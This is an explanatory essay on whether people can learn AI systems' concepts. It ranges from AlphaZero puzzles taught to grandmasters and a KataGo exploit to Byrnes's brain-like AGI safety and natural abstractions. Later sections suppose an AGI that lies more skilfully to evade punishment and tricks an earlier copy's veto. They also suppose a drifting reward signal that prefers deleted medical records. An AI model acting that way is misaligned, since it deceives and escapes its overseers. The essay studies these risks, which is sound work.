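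The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) first checked its method on concepts that people already have. It reports that in layer 19, one of the layers it later searched, directions for well-known strategic themes passed 92 per cent of tests on new positions. Pushing the activations along such a direction could also make AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the direction affects the choice of move.

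### Two filters

Many of the candidates were useless or already familiar. To find concepts that could be taught, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose the latest version that agreed with the finished AlphaZero on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained the student to imitate AlphaZero's moves on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. It improved faster than a student that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples took it as far as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training would have.

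This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the rule for choosing a student, so it doesn't show that nearly everything in AlphaZero is unteachable. Some candidates may have failed because no suitable student existed, and the paper doesn't separately report how many concepts a student tried and failed to learn.

The other filter was for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857. A candidate passed if combining directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than combining the same number from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both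 filters.

Grandmasters may know a concept that doesn't appear in their games, because they reject it as too risky or avoid the openings in which it comes up. Looking for concepts missing from their games is a reasonable way to find unusual ideas, but only a player can say whether an idea is new to them.

### Four grandmasters

The preprint thanks the four grandmasters who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved four new ones. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

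| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because results split this way across 13 concepts should give at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error implies.

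The study also had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned only that AlphaZero's answers tend to be strange, and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at this level are less susceptible because they look for unobvious ideas anyway. A group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to show whether the grandmasters had learned more than this. The student networks did have this comparison, and those taught one concept also got better at unrelated positions, so some of what they learned was general. Kramnik was also already familiar with AlphaZero's style, because he had co-written the earlier study and analysed AlphaZero's games for it.

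The experiment suggests that some of AlphaZero's unusual ideas can probably be taught to some of the world's best players, after a filter has removed those that another network couldn't learn. This is a narrower claim than the preprint's description of AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction. If AlphaZero has concepts that no person could learn, this procedure would tend to discard them before a grandmaster saw them.

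### What the grandmasters learned

One concept combines improving White's pieces with weakening Black's position. In one puzzle, White's bishop attacks a knight, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats to a square it could have gone to at once. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king so exposed that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, which justifies the seemingly wasted move. In another puzzle, White eventually pushes a pawn that stands in front of its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept called the pawn move "not natural". They solved none of the four puzzles at first, and two of four new ones after studying the concept.

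Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they were surprised by where AlphaZero combined these ideas. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of pieces than people do, and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. It also doesn't get tired or run short of time, so it has less reason to choose the safer of two good plans. A person may fully understand a plan like AlphaZero's and still be unable to calculate whether it works.

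Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The concept seems to be learnable, at least in part, but nobody has put it into words. Chick sexers were in a similar position until someone circled the bead in a photograph, and perhaps a chess writer will one day identify the feature these puzzles share. Other concepts may take more examples to learn. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up material for space, but missed it in a later puzzle on the same concept.

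### When the opening is unfamiliar

Chess960 is a form of chess in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order, so memorized openings don't help. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues used it in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025) to study a network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search but is much weaker at Chess960. Experts labelled each of 240 Chess960 positions with one of six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre. Lomasov and colleagues then trained probes on ordinary chess positions and tested them on both ordinary and Chess960 positions.

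The probes were less accurate on Chess960. Accuracy for the most successful type fell from 84 to 72 per cent for well-placed knights and from 77 to 73 per cent for control of the centre. The abstract mentions drops of 10 to 20 per cent, but the falls for individual concepts range from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points. Lomasov and colleagues take the drop to mean that the network relies on memorized patterns rather than abstract understanding. It probably does to some extent, but the probes were trained only on ordinary positions, which could explain part of the drop. Human masters also do worse at recalling mirror-image boards, even though they understand chess, so doing worse on unfamiliar positions doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding.

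The probes also detected human concepts more accurately in the network's early layers (70 to 85 per cent) than in the fifteenth of its 18 layers (50 to 65 per cent). Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable. But they compared layers of one finished network, and later layers are later stages in choosing a move, not stronger versions of the network. By those stages, the network may already have used the information about the centre. Testing their conclusion would require comparing weaker and stronger networks. McGrath and colleagues did something like this with AlphaZero, and found that most human concepts became easier to detect as it improved, with a few exceptions such as threats.

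### Go after AlphaGo

Go is a much larger test of whether people can learn from a stronger player. In March 2016 AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators because it placed a stone further from the edge than players thought sensible at that stage. Within a couple of years, professionals could train with programs of similar strength on their own computers.

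In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each move, and rated the move by how close this came to the chance after the moves the program would have chosen. To measure novelty, they recorded when each game first departed from every earlier game in the database. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo. Players also tried new moves more often, and those moves were better than new moves had been before.

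Some of this could be memorization. A player who learned an opening from a program would score well for quality, and for novelty too if no professional had played it before. There is also no comparison group of professionals without access to AI. Still, it is hard to explain without AI why new moves improved across the whole profession when they did. People could absorb enough of what AlphaGo's successors had learned to play better within a few years. The professionals still lose to the programs, so much of the programs' skill has not passed to them.

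People can also understand things about Go that the programs miss. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an AI to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest programs. Their AI learned to win by surrounding a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe. The American amateur Kellin Pelrine learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. Even after millions of practice games, KataGo evidently lacked some of what a good amateur can grasp about when a group is in danger.

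### A cue that radiologists don't know

In medicine, networks can detect a patient's race from X-rays, which radiologists apparently don't know how to do. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays alone. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on the same measure used for radiologists' first impressions of mammograms, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

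Gichoya and colleagues tested several possible explanations. Body mass index scored only 0.55 as a predictor of race, and the patients' diseases scored only 0.61. The networks also kept much of their accuracy on images filtered so heavily that a person could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

In 2024 William Lotter found part of the answer in how hospitals take and process the images. Adjusting settings such as the contrast or the area shown changed which race a network predicted, and some of these settings differed between groups of patients in the original data. Researchers still don't have a complete account of the cue.

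This is a weaker example of a concept beyond the experts than it first seems. Race is an everyday social category, and the networks only found a new way to predict which category a patient had chosen. Radiologists also have no reason to practise the task. Beginners can learn the gist of an abnormal tissue image from a short course with feedback. Until radiologists get similar training with race, we can't say that people are unable to learn the cue.

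### New words for machine concepts

If a machine has a useful concept that people lack, people will need a way to refer to it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for such concepts, and for human concepts they want machines to learn. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where the two seem to agree. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The familiar name makes it easy to forget that the unit might respond to things no reader would call sentiment, and a new word would remind people to check.

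They also think that using words keeps explanations at a useful level of detail. A complete list of a network's activations is exact but explains nothing, while a remark like "AlphaZero doesn't mind losing pieces" is too vague to predict a move. A word stays in use only if people can apply it in many situations and still learn something from it. People can also combine words, as they did with "house" and "boat".

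Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in ordinary language may exist for any concept, but point out how hard it would be to talk about houses if people had to describe one every time. A single word avoids that difficulty, and chess players get the same benefit from chunks. But, as with chess openings, a name doesn't teach anyone the concept. The four grandmasters learned from examples without any new words. Hewitt and colleagues make much the same point about names, and add that a new word will succeed only if its concept is just beyond what the learner already understands.

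They tried the idea on a language model, which represents each word as a list of numbers. They added a new word and adjusted only its numbers. One new word made the model's answers keep to a required length, and another made them more varied. They trained a third to stand for what the model itself rates as a good answer. The first two teach the model human concepts, which is easier than learning concepts from the model because people already know what the words should mean.

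A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), tried the other direction by asking models to explain their new words. Researchers trained one word to make a model give wrong answers, starting from the numbers that represent the unrelated word "single". They then asked the model what kind of answers the new word describes. A second model summarized the replies and correctly identified the meaning as incorrect answers. Everyone already has that concept, and the researchers knew in advance what the word meant. For a concept nobody has yet, they could test the model's description by using it in place of the new word and checking whether the model's behaviour changed in the same way. A person would still have to learn to use the concept before it could count as human-recognizable.

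## What would differ in a brain-like AGI that learned for longer

AlphaZero's concepts are all about one game, and it formed no new ones after its training ended. A brain-like AGI would learn about everything it encountered for as long as it ran. Byrnes argues that it would therefore invent concepts of its own and add them to its world-model.

In one of his examples, the machine has learned that people usually buy less of something when its price rises, and then reads many studies in which a minimum wage did not cause unemployment. It has to revise its world-model until the two fit together. Economists reconciled the two partly with the concept of monopsony, the power of an employer with few competitors to hold wages down. The machine might arrive at the same concept, or at one nobody has named that explains the studies equally well. Either way, it would keep the concept and use it to interpret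 what it read next.

### A data dump of Carlsen's brain

Byrnes compares reading such a world-model to getting a data dump of the connections in chess champion Magnus Carlsen's brain during a game and trying to judge how he is doing. For this reason, he argues, people couldn't supervise a brain-like AGI by grading its thoughts one at a time. Even if they could read the thoughts, there would be too many to grade. A machine running at human speed might have ten thoughts a second, and Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to run 10 to 100 times faster than that, with millions of them at work.

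The comparison gives less reason to worry about an AGI's concepts than it seems to. Carlsen's chunks probably resemble those of other masters, which a child can learn one at a time. Yet nobody could find a castled king in a list of brain connections, because such a list would be unreadable even if it contained only familiar ideas. The comparison also leaves out Carlsen himself, who could tell us that he was losing.

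Another objection, from a reader of Byrnes's series, is that Carlsen's own Steering Subsystem can't follow his thoughts about chess, so human supervisors might not need to follow a machine's. Byrnes revised the passage in March 2026 to allow for this. The machine might produce a scorecard with entries for things people care about, such as honesty, and nobody would have to read the thoughts behind it. This would work only if the entries kept their meaning as the world-model changed.

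### Lifting human limits

A machine needn't share all the biological limits on human learning, the most obvious of which is lifespan. A physicist who never aged could keep learning for centuries, and would presumably form more concepts of the kind physicists already have. Other people might still be unable to learn some of them. If a concept took 200 years of preparation, no one with a normal lifespan could learn it, even if every lesson was easy. But textbooks have been good at shortening such preparation, so this would happen only where no shortcut exists.

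Thinking faster has much the same effect as living longer, because a slow learner with the same brain could eventually work out anything a fast one does. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (revised January 2026), Byrnes estimates that silicon chips operate about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if programmers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running many parts in parallel, the machine would think 1,000 times faster than a person and could get 20 years of experience in a week. Byrnes adds that the real figure could be much lower, or even higher.

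Copying a trained system would save the years that every human expert spends catching up. Byrnes imagines duplicating a skilled adult 1,000 times and sending the copies to 1,000 different jobs. Each copy would need some training for its job, but none would have to grow up again. The copies might still produce the kind of concepts humans do, but the full body of those concepts might be as hard to survey as the classification of finite simple groups.

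A larger working memory could change which concepts a learner can form. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, suggests that superintelligent systems could hold enormous quantities "in mind" at once. People can relate about four variables together. Four yes-or-no variables have 16 combinations and twelve have 4,096, so a machine that could consider all twelve might notice a pattern that doesn't show up in any four of them. People might be able to use such a pattern only through a formula. Nobody knows how many such patterns there are. Byrnes mentions that programmers could give an AGI ten times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a human brain, but more neurons wouldn't necessarily mean a larger working memory.

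Machines might also share what they learn without putting it into words. Byrnes describes ten copies of a machine that each talk to a different person for an hour and then merge the changes to their connections. He thinks this might teach the machine almost as much as ten conversations in a row. Merging could be harder for new concepts, since two copies might store the same discovery in different places. But if it worked, one machine could pass on a skill like a radiologist's ability to spot abnormalities in scans without having to teach it.

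People can usually build on one another's concepts only if they can teach them, which helps keep science in a form that can be put into words. Machines that shared concepts by merging their connections could spend years building one concept on another without being able to put any of them into words. Each step might be small enough for a person to understand, but people would have no textbook from which to learn the earlier steps.

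### A year at 100 times human speed

If a brain-like AGI ran for a year at 100 times human speed, the top of the range Byrnes expects, it would do the equivalent of 876,000 hours of human thinking. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would need 438 years to match that, or about eleven 40-year careers.

Eleven careers is a modest amount of work, since about a hundred mathematicians worked on the classification of finite simple groups alone. On a power-law practice curve with b = 0.4, eleven careers of practice would make the machine only about 2.6 times as fast at a task as one career would, though such curves can't predict new concepts. Copying would matter far more, because a thousand copies would do as much thinking in the year as about 11,000 people do in their careers.

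These figures don't include time spent waiting for experiments. A drug trial that follows patients for 18 months takes 18 months however fast the researcher thinks, so a machine working on Alzheimer's disease would have 150 years of thinking time before it had the results. If each experiment takes a week and depends on the result of the last, the machine can do 52 in a year, the same as a human researcher. It could plan them better, and its copies could run many experiments at once if they had enough laboratories.

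Live conversation with people would also slow the machine down. Byrnes points out that if its training included thousands of hours of it, they would take up most of the training time. At 1,000 times human speed, the machine could get 20 years of other experience in a week, but 5,000 hours of conversation would take 30 weeks of talking day and night.

Mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments. In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes said they had built their subject more or less without feedback from the world. A fast machine's concepts would therefore probably differ most from human ones in mathematics and other subjects that need little besides thought.

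### A frozen signal in a changing world-model

Byrnes worries about new concepts largely because of how they could affect a machine's motives. In his theory of the brain, the Steering Subsystem can't interpret learned ideas, so it relies on circuits he calls Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict a particular built-in reaction from activity in the world-model. Asterisk gives the example of laughter. Babies laugh when they sense a little danger but are basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. The Thought Assessor for laughter learns which thoughts go with this reaction, and as the child grows up, it comes to respond to jokes as well. The Asterisk article describes the theory as promising but says its details are far from validated.

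Programmers could train a Thought Assessor for an idea they choose, such as human flourishing. In Byrnes's sketch, the machine watches many videos while people label the moments that show human flourishing, and the Thought Assessor learns which activity in the world-model goes with the labels. The programmers then freeze the Thought Assessor and reward the machine for thoughts that activate it, but the world-model keeps changing.

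Here is an invented example with a Thought Assessor that responds to only two units in the world-model. At the time of the freeze, unit 1 is active for thoughts about people smiling and unit 2 for thoughts about people in good health. A year later, the machine has learned a great deal about medicine, and unit 2 has come to mean that nobody has a recorded illness:

| When | Thought | Unit 1 (counts double) | Unit 2 (counts triple) | Score |
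|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the freeze | A family enjoys a picnic | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| At the freeze | A clinic deletes its patients' records | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A year later | The same picnic, with one child who has mild asthma on record | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A year later | The same clinic deletes its records | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The machine now prefers the deleted records to the picnic, although nobody has altered the Thought Assessor. Byrnes thinks that with more drift, the signal could end up pointing at something totally random. The drift might be slow, though, because a world-model that uses a unit for many purposes can't easily change what that unit stands for.

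Even a signal that never drifted could cause trouble. The concept of flourishing is a loose set of associations, and no real future would match it perfectly. A very powerful machine looking for the best match might stop human society from ever changing, or replace people with an endless game of *The Sims*. Byrnes offers these as guesses and says the result might also be a pretty good future.

In Byrnes's theory, a human brain keeps correcting its Thought Assessors, as when someone expects a food to be sweet and finds out by tasting it whether it is. No sense organ detects flourishing, so people would have to keep supplying the labels. Byrnes suggests that the machine might go back to labelled videos from time to time. This should help for as long as people can recognize flourishing, which gets harder as the machine considers futures unlike anything that has been filmed.

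### Extending a concept to new cases

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept to situations it wasn't made for. People had to do this with death once ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working. Doctors and lawmakers had to decide whether such a patient was dead, and more biology couldn't settle the question, because they had never needed a concept of death that separated the heart from the brain. Byrnes sees the same difficulty with flourishing. In a future of superintelligent octopuses and people merged with computers, the AGI would have no correct answer to look up about what counts as flourishing.

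He is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could notice when a concept was breaking down, for example by raising an alarm if signals for happiness and health that had always agreed suddenly disagreed. Deciding what to do next is harder. The machine could drop any plan that set off the alarm, but if nearly every plan did, it would get nothing done, and the programmers would be tempted to make it less cautious. It could also stop and print out the activity in its world-model for people to judge. That works for a program that sorts photographs, because people can look at the puzzling photograph, but a printout of a thought would be as hard to read as the dump of Carlsen's brain.

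Alternatively, the machine could want to ask people what they mean, as a considerate assistant would. But this motive also depends on learned concepts. The machine would have to judge what to do if its supervisor was drunk or its own question was leading, and nothing outside its motives would correct it if it judged badly. Another safety researcher, Paul Christiano, has argued that a helpful machine would tend to correct faults in its own helpfulness. Byrnes says he is uncertain but leans towards pessimism.

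### Asking the machine to explain

If an AGI could talk, people might not need to read its thoughts. Human experts explain themselves in ordinary language, and the AGI could presumably do the same. It might even be an unusually good teacher, because at 100 times human speed it would have the equivalent of more than an hour and a half to plan each minute of an explanation.

Experts aren't reliable guides to their own thinking, though. Chess players, for example, are poor at pointing out their own chunks. A machine might be no better, and might sincerely give a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision.

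A brain-like AGI might also lie, and Byrnes points out that programmers can punish only the lies they catch, which could teach it to lie more skilfully. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests that the AGI should perhaps have a motive common among nerds, the desire to figure out the truth and share it. But honesty is another concept in the world-model, so a frozen signal for it could drift, as one for flourishing could. The AGI might come to count an explanation as honest even if the explanation left out whatever would most worry the listener.

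People can partly check an explanation without trusting the machine. Someone who has learned a new concept should be able to predict the machine's decisions in new cases, as the grandmasters tried to predict AlphaZero's moves. Someone other than the machine should choose the cases, because a dishonest machine would pick easy ones. Programmers could also consult a copy saved before the machine learned the concept. Byrnes thinks it may be a good idea to give an earlier copy a veto over some of the machine's later behaviour. But the later version might trick the earlier one, or the veto might hold back a version that had changed for the better.

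The listener's concepts can also be a problem. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who are aligned with ants. These humans do work that ants have concepts for, such as building bridges and defending the colony, which keeps them from investigating the world scientifically. He worries that human concepts may be too limited to give a superintelligent AI useful guidance. People are better placed than ants because they can learn new concepts, but they may not know which ones to ask about.

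### Old concepts and a human childhood

A machine could explain itself more easily if it kept everyday concepts beside its new ones, as trained scientists seem to. It would also have a practical reason to keep them, because knowing which concepts people use helps predict what people will do. Byrnes has suggested adding 30,000 Thought Assessors, one for each word in the dictionary, so that programmers could see which everyday concepts were active. He also warns that Thought Assessors may give only a small and distorted view of the world-model. A new concept might show up as a misleading mixture of old ones.

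A machine can also keep a concept without using it to decide anything, as physicists do with the everyday idea of cold. In the 2026 interview, Byrnes argued that AIs built from language models would rewrite much of their earlier knowledge and replace many of their intuitions if they kept learning for a century, though he doubts they could learn this way at all. Human intuitions have proved more durable, but people use everyday concepts all day, and a machine that dealt mostly with other machines might not.

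Some people propose giving an AGI a human upbringing so that its later concepts would grow out of ones it shared with people. Byrnes replies in *Two paths forward* that this isn't enough. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, sometimes with terrible injuries as a result. These animals lack the inborn drives that make children respond to such care. A machine that never stopped learning would also tend to settle into ways of thinking that suit its rewards and the real world, much as grown children who move to a distant city often drop their parents' habits.

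Byrnes still thinks childhood matters. People from different cultures have different ideas of a good life, and an AGI might do something irreversible before it had outgrown its early desires. He is more favourable to a 2017 proposal by Jilk and colleagues to build human social drives into the machine before raising it among people. He guesses this would probably work but doubts it is necessary or practical. He thinks the machine might learn mostly by watching sped-up videos of people.

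Byrnes is mainly discussing values here, and an upbringing might do more for concepts. A machine that grew up among people would learn "promise" and "debt" from much the same examples as they did, and could use those words to explain what it learned later. This shared starting point wouldn't keep the machine's later concepts close to common sense, since physicists who had human childhoods still gave up picturing the electron.

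## Whether better world-models converge on human concepts

A machine's concepts could also stay close to human ones, however it was trained, if the structure of the world makes certain concepts useful for modelling it. Any learner that models the world well may then end up with those concepts, and better world-models could be easier for people to understand.

### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who helped to found interpretability research on neural networks, has guessed how easy models will be to understand as they become more powerful. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, reported the guess in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), warning that it was his own interpretation of what Olah believed. Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand because they contain only a few numbers. Stronger models are harder because, Olah suggests, they lack the capacity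 to express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. His guess is that as models approach human ability, their concepts become clear and recognizable to people, and that beyond that point the concepts stay clear but become alien.

Olah had some evidence for the rise in the middle of the curve. He found InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker one from 2012. The fall at the end is speculation. Hubinger suspected that the fall comes from assuming that people inspect networks unaided, and that people with AI tools might keep up for longer. AlphaZero loosely fits the curve. Most human chess concepts became easier to detect in it as it improved, but a few, such as threats, later became harder.

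The curve places concepts on one scale from subhuman to superhuman, so an improving machine has to pass through human concepts. But concepts can differ in many ways, and a machine might reach human ability with a different set that predicts equally well. Networks that labelled photographs about as accurately as people still made strange mistakes, such as taking a dark, shiny stone for a sea lion. If their concepts had only been less developed than an adult's, they should have made the mistakes of a small child. A defender of the curve can answer that these networks had seen only a narrow set of still photographs, for which odd concepts were good enough. That may be right, but a machine could still be at several points on the scale at once. If a third of its concepts were cruder than people's, a third similar and a third more advanced, someone inspecting the machine would have trouble understanding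 the mixture.

### Natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth described the natural abstraction hypothesis in episode 15 of the podcast AXRP. According to this hypothesis, many kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same summaries of the physical world, which he calls natural abstractions, and people already use most of them.

Wentworth thinks concepts come mainly from information that still matters at a distance. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to how the gear turns. Noise wipes out almost all other information about the atoms before it can affect anything far away. He has proved a version of this for worlds like ours, where things directly affect only their neighbours. In such worlds, information can stay relevant over very long distances only if almost none of it is lost on the way. The theorem doesn't cover what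 a learner would do with that information.

Wentworth points to babies as evidence about learners, since they can pick up the word "apple" from one or two examples. Even if pictures had only nine squares, each black or white, there would be 512 possible pictures and about 10^154 ways to sort them into apples and non-apples. A baby must therefore favour a tiny fraction of the possible categories before hearing the word. Wentworth thinks natural abstractions explain this. But babies also have similar brains, so evolution could have given them the same preferences even if other kinds of learner would form different categories.

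Wentworth expects advanced AI to use concepts that people don't have. He compares them to snow for someone who grew up in a desert, who has no concept of it but would quickly form one on seeing it. He makes an exception for machines with so much hardware that some of their concepts literally wouldn't fit in a human brain.

Snow is a favourable example because the newcomer can see and touch it. Quantum mechanics is harder, since the CHSH result rules out the picture that people would find most natural. Physics students learn the theory anyway, which supports Wentworth's view that an unfamiliar concept can be learnable, but they need years of mathematics first.

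### A coin with an unknown bias

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn the hypothesis into mathematics. A latent variable is something a learner uses to explain what it observes, as a doctor uses an infection to explain a fever and a cough. It is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know the latent, the parts of the world it covers tell you nothing more about one another.
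- **Redundancy:** you can work out the latent from any one of the parts alone.

For example, suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, with no idea beforehand how biased it is. Its true chance of landing heads is 70 per cent, and the first batch has 712 heads. Knowing only that result, they should expect about 712 heads in the second batch. If they also knew the bias, they should expect 700, whatever happened in the first batch, so the bias satisfies mediation. They can also estimate the bias from either batch to within about 3 percentage points, so the bias comes close to satisfying redundancy.

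Other summaries of the same flips satisfy only one condition:

| Summary | Makes the batches independent? | Recoverable from either batch? |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Almost exactly |
| The exact number of heads in the first batch | Yes | No, only from the first |
| Whether a batch had more heads or more tails | No | Nearly always |

In a looser form of redundancy, you can still recover the latent after leaving out any one part. A single roll reveals little about a die's bias, but any 999 rolls out of 1,000 give nearly the same estimate of it. Wentworth and Lorell get tighter results by grouping the rolls into two large batches, as with the coin.

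Wentworth and Lorell prove that a summary satisfying mediation determines any summary that satisfies redundancy. The batches share information only through the mediating summary, so it must contain anything you can learn from each batch on its own. The coin's bias, for instance, should tell you which side came up more often. But the less likely side can still win over 1,000 flips, so they calculate the average uncertainty over all possible biases. Knowing one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won in the other, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winning side, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing.

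### Translation in one direction

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to concepts by imagining two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latents. Each learner's latent must account for everything the two parts have in common. Alice can be certain that her latent can be worked out from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. The "only if" follows because Bob could use either part itself as his latent, so Alice's must be recoverable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

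The theorem guarantees translation in only one direction. If Alice thinks about the coin's bias and Bob about the exact number of heads in the first batch, she can estimate the bias well from his number, but he can't recover the exact number from the bias. If Alice is a person and Bob a machine, the machine's world-model contains her natural concepts, but it may also contain concepts that she couldn't work out from hers. Translation works both ways only if both of them use natural latents. The theorem therefore gives more reason to expect that a machine could represent what people want than that people could follow its thinking.

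The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob predict equally well, at least for the two parts. This is reasonable for coins and gears, but a machine that had learned for much longer would often predict better than people, and the theorem doesn't cover those cases. Some parts of the world have no natural latent. Even when a concept can in principle be worked out from a world-model, finding it may take a very long calculation. If people could find it, they could look for it again after the world-model changed, which would help with the drift that worries Byrnes.

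### Different goals, different concepts

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that learners share concepts mostly because they are alike. In one of its examples, a program plays a game by moving a cursor over a grid of 36 squares and can turn each square black or white. If the program scores points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, it will benefit from the categories "top" and "bottom". If it scores for white squares around the edge and black ones in the middle, it will need "edge" and "middle" instead. The two programs could form different concepts even with the same grid, controls and memory. A program with plenty of memory might form none, since it could store what to do with each square separately.

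Honeybees dance to tell other bees where to find flowers. People didn't form the bees' concept of this dance by default. Scientists had to set out to learn it, and understanding it took them years of study. The essay takes this as evidence against convergence.

A defender of the hypothesis replied that it does predict agreement between learners with different goals, if those goals require general abilities. A limited learner may use only some of the natural abstractions, but a very capable one will need nearly all of them. Differences in senses should also matter less as learners improve. For example, people can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they now have concepts of both. On this view, the hypothesis is testable only if someone can measure a learner's generality without counting the natural abstractions it uses. Otherwise, any failure could be blamed on a lack of generality.

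The honeybee example counts less against the idea that people could understand a machine. People and bees didn't converge on the same concepts, but people learned what the bees' dance means. A concept can be recognizable to people even if nobody would have come up with it without studying the creature or machine that uses it.

### One world at many scales

Physics gives a reason to doubt that good learners will end up with a single set of concepts. Light reflecting inside a cup of coffee makes a bright curve on the surface. Ray theory predicts that the curve is infinitely bright. Wave theory predicts finite brightness and fine fringes beside the curve, but physicists still use rays to explain the curve's shape. The philosopher Robert Batterman has argued from such cases that physical theories don't reduce neatly to one another. If physics is a collection of theories that work at different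 scales, more learning might add theories without ever unifying them.

This counts against a single final set of concepts, but people and machines could still share most of the patches, since physicists built them and students learn several. A machine's concepts would differ from people's mainly at scales where people have no good theory.

No machine could predict a forest by modeling it as quantum fields, because even a single water molecule is too complicated to describe in full. Even a sufficiently capable predictor would therefore need summaries, as people do, contrary to another suggestion that it would model everything as quantum fields and have no use for trees or people as concepts. Its summaries could be more detailed than people's, and they wouldn't necessarily divide the forest into trees.

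### What Yudkowsky expects to differ

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, to this hypothesis. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI's concepts would be utterly alien. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10 to 20 per cent. Wentworth thinks that if he is, people couldn't reliably express an instruction in terms of the machine's concepts, interpretability would offer only loose correlations, and a 99 per cent probability of doom would be reasonable.

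Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than Wentworth's summary of him. He said he wouldn't be surprised to find recognizable thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts about what one can do with things, and the largest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own mind. His example is "easy to understand", a category that a machine that never experiences effort might lack, or might replace with several that don't match the human one. He also considers human values heavily reflective.

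A machine that had to predict people would still have a reason to learn what they find easy or what they value. Wentworth is more confident that the things people value are natural abstractions than that human values themselves are. Cultures differ over how much liberty matters, for example, but people can argue about it only because they share some idea of what liberty is.

### Comparing neural networks

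Researchers have tried to measure convergence in existing AI. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory that objects are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

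Huh and colleagues compared vision and language networks using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. A network represents each image or caption as a list of numbers, so the researchers could find the ten other images that a vision network places closest to a given image, and the ten other captions that a language network places closest to that image's caption. The score is the share of the two sets that match. If three of the ten captions belong to three of the ten images, the score is 0.3. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues reported that better language networks agreed more closely with vision networks.

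Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspected that 1,024 images were too few. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only a handful of other cars to be close to, so the networks can agree for lack of alternatives. They repeated the test with larger collections:

| Images and captions | Overlap among the ten nearest | Overlap of the single nearest |
|---|---|---|
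| 1,024 | 13.5% | 5.8% |
| 15 million | 0.8% | 0.1% |

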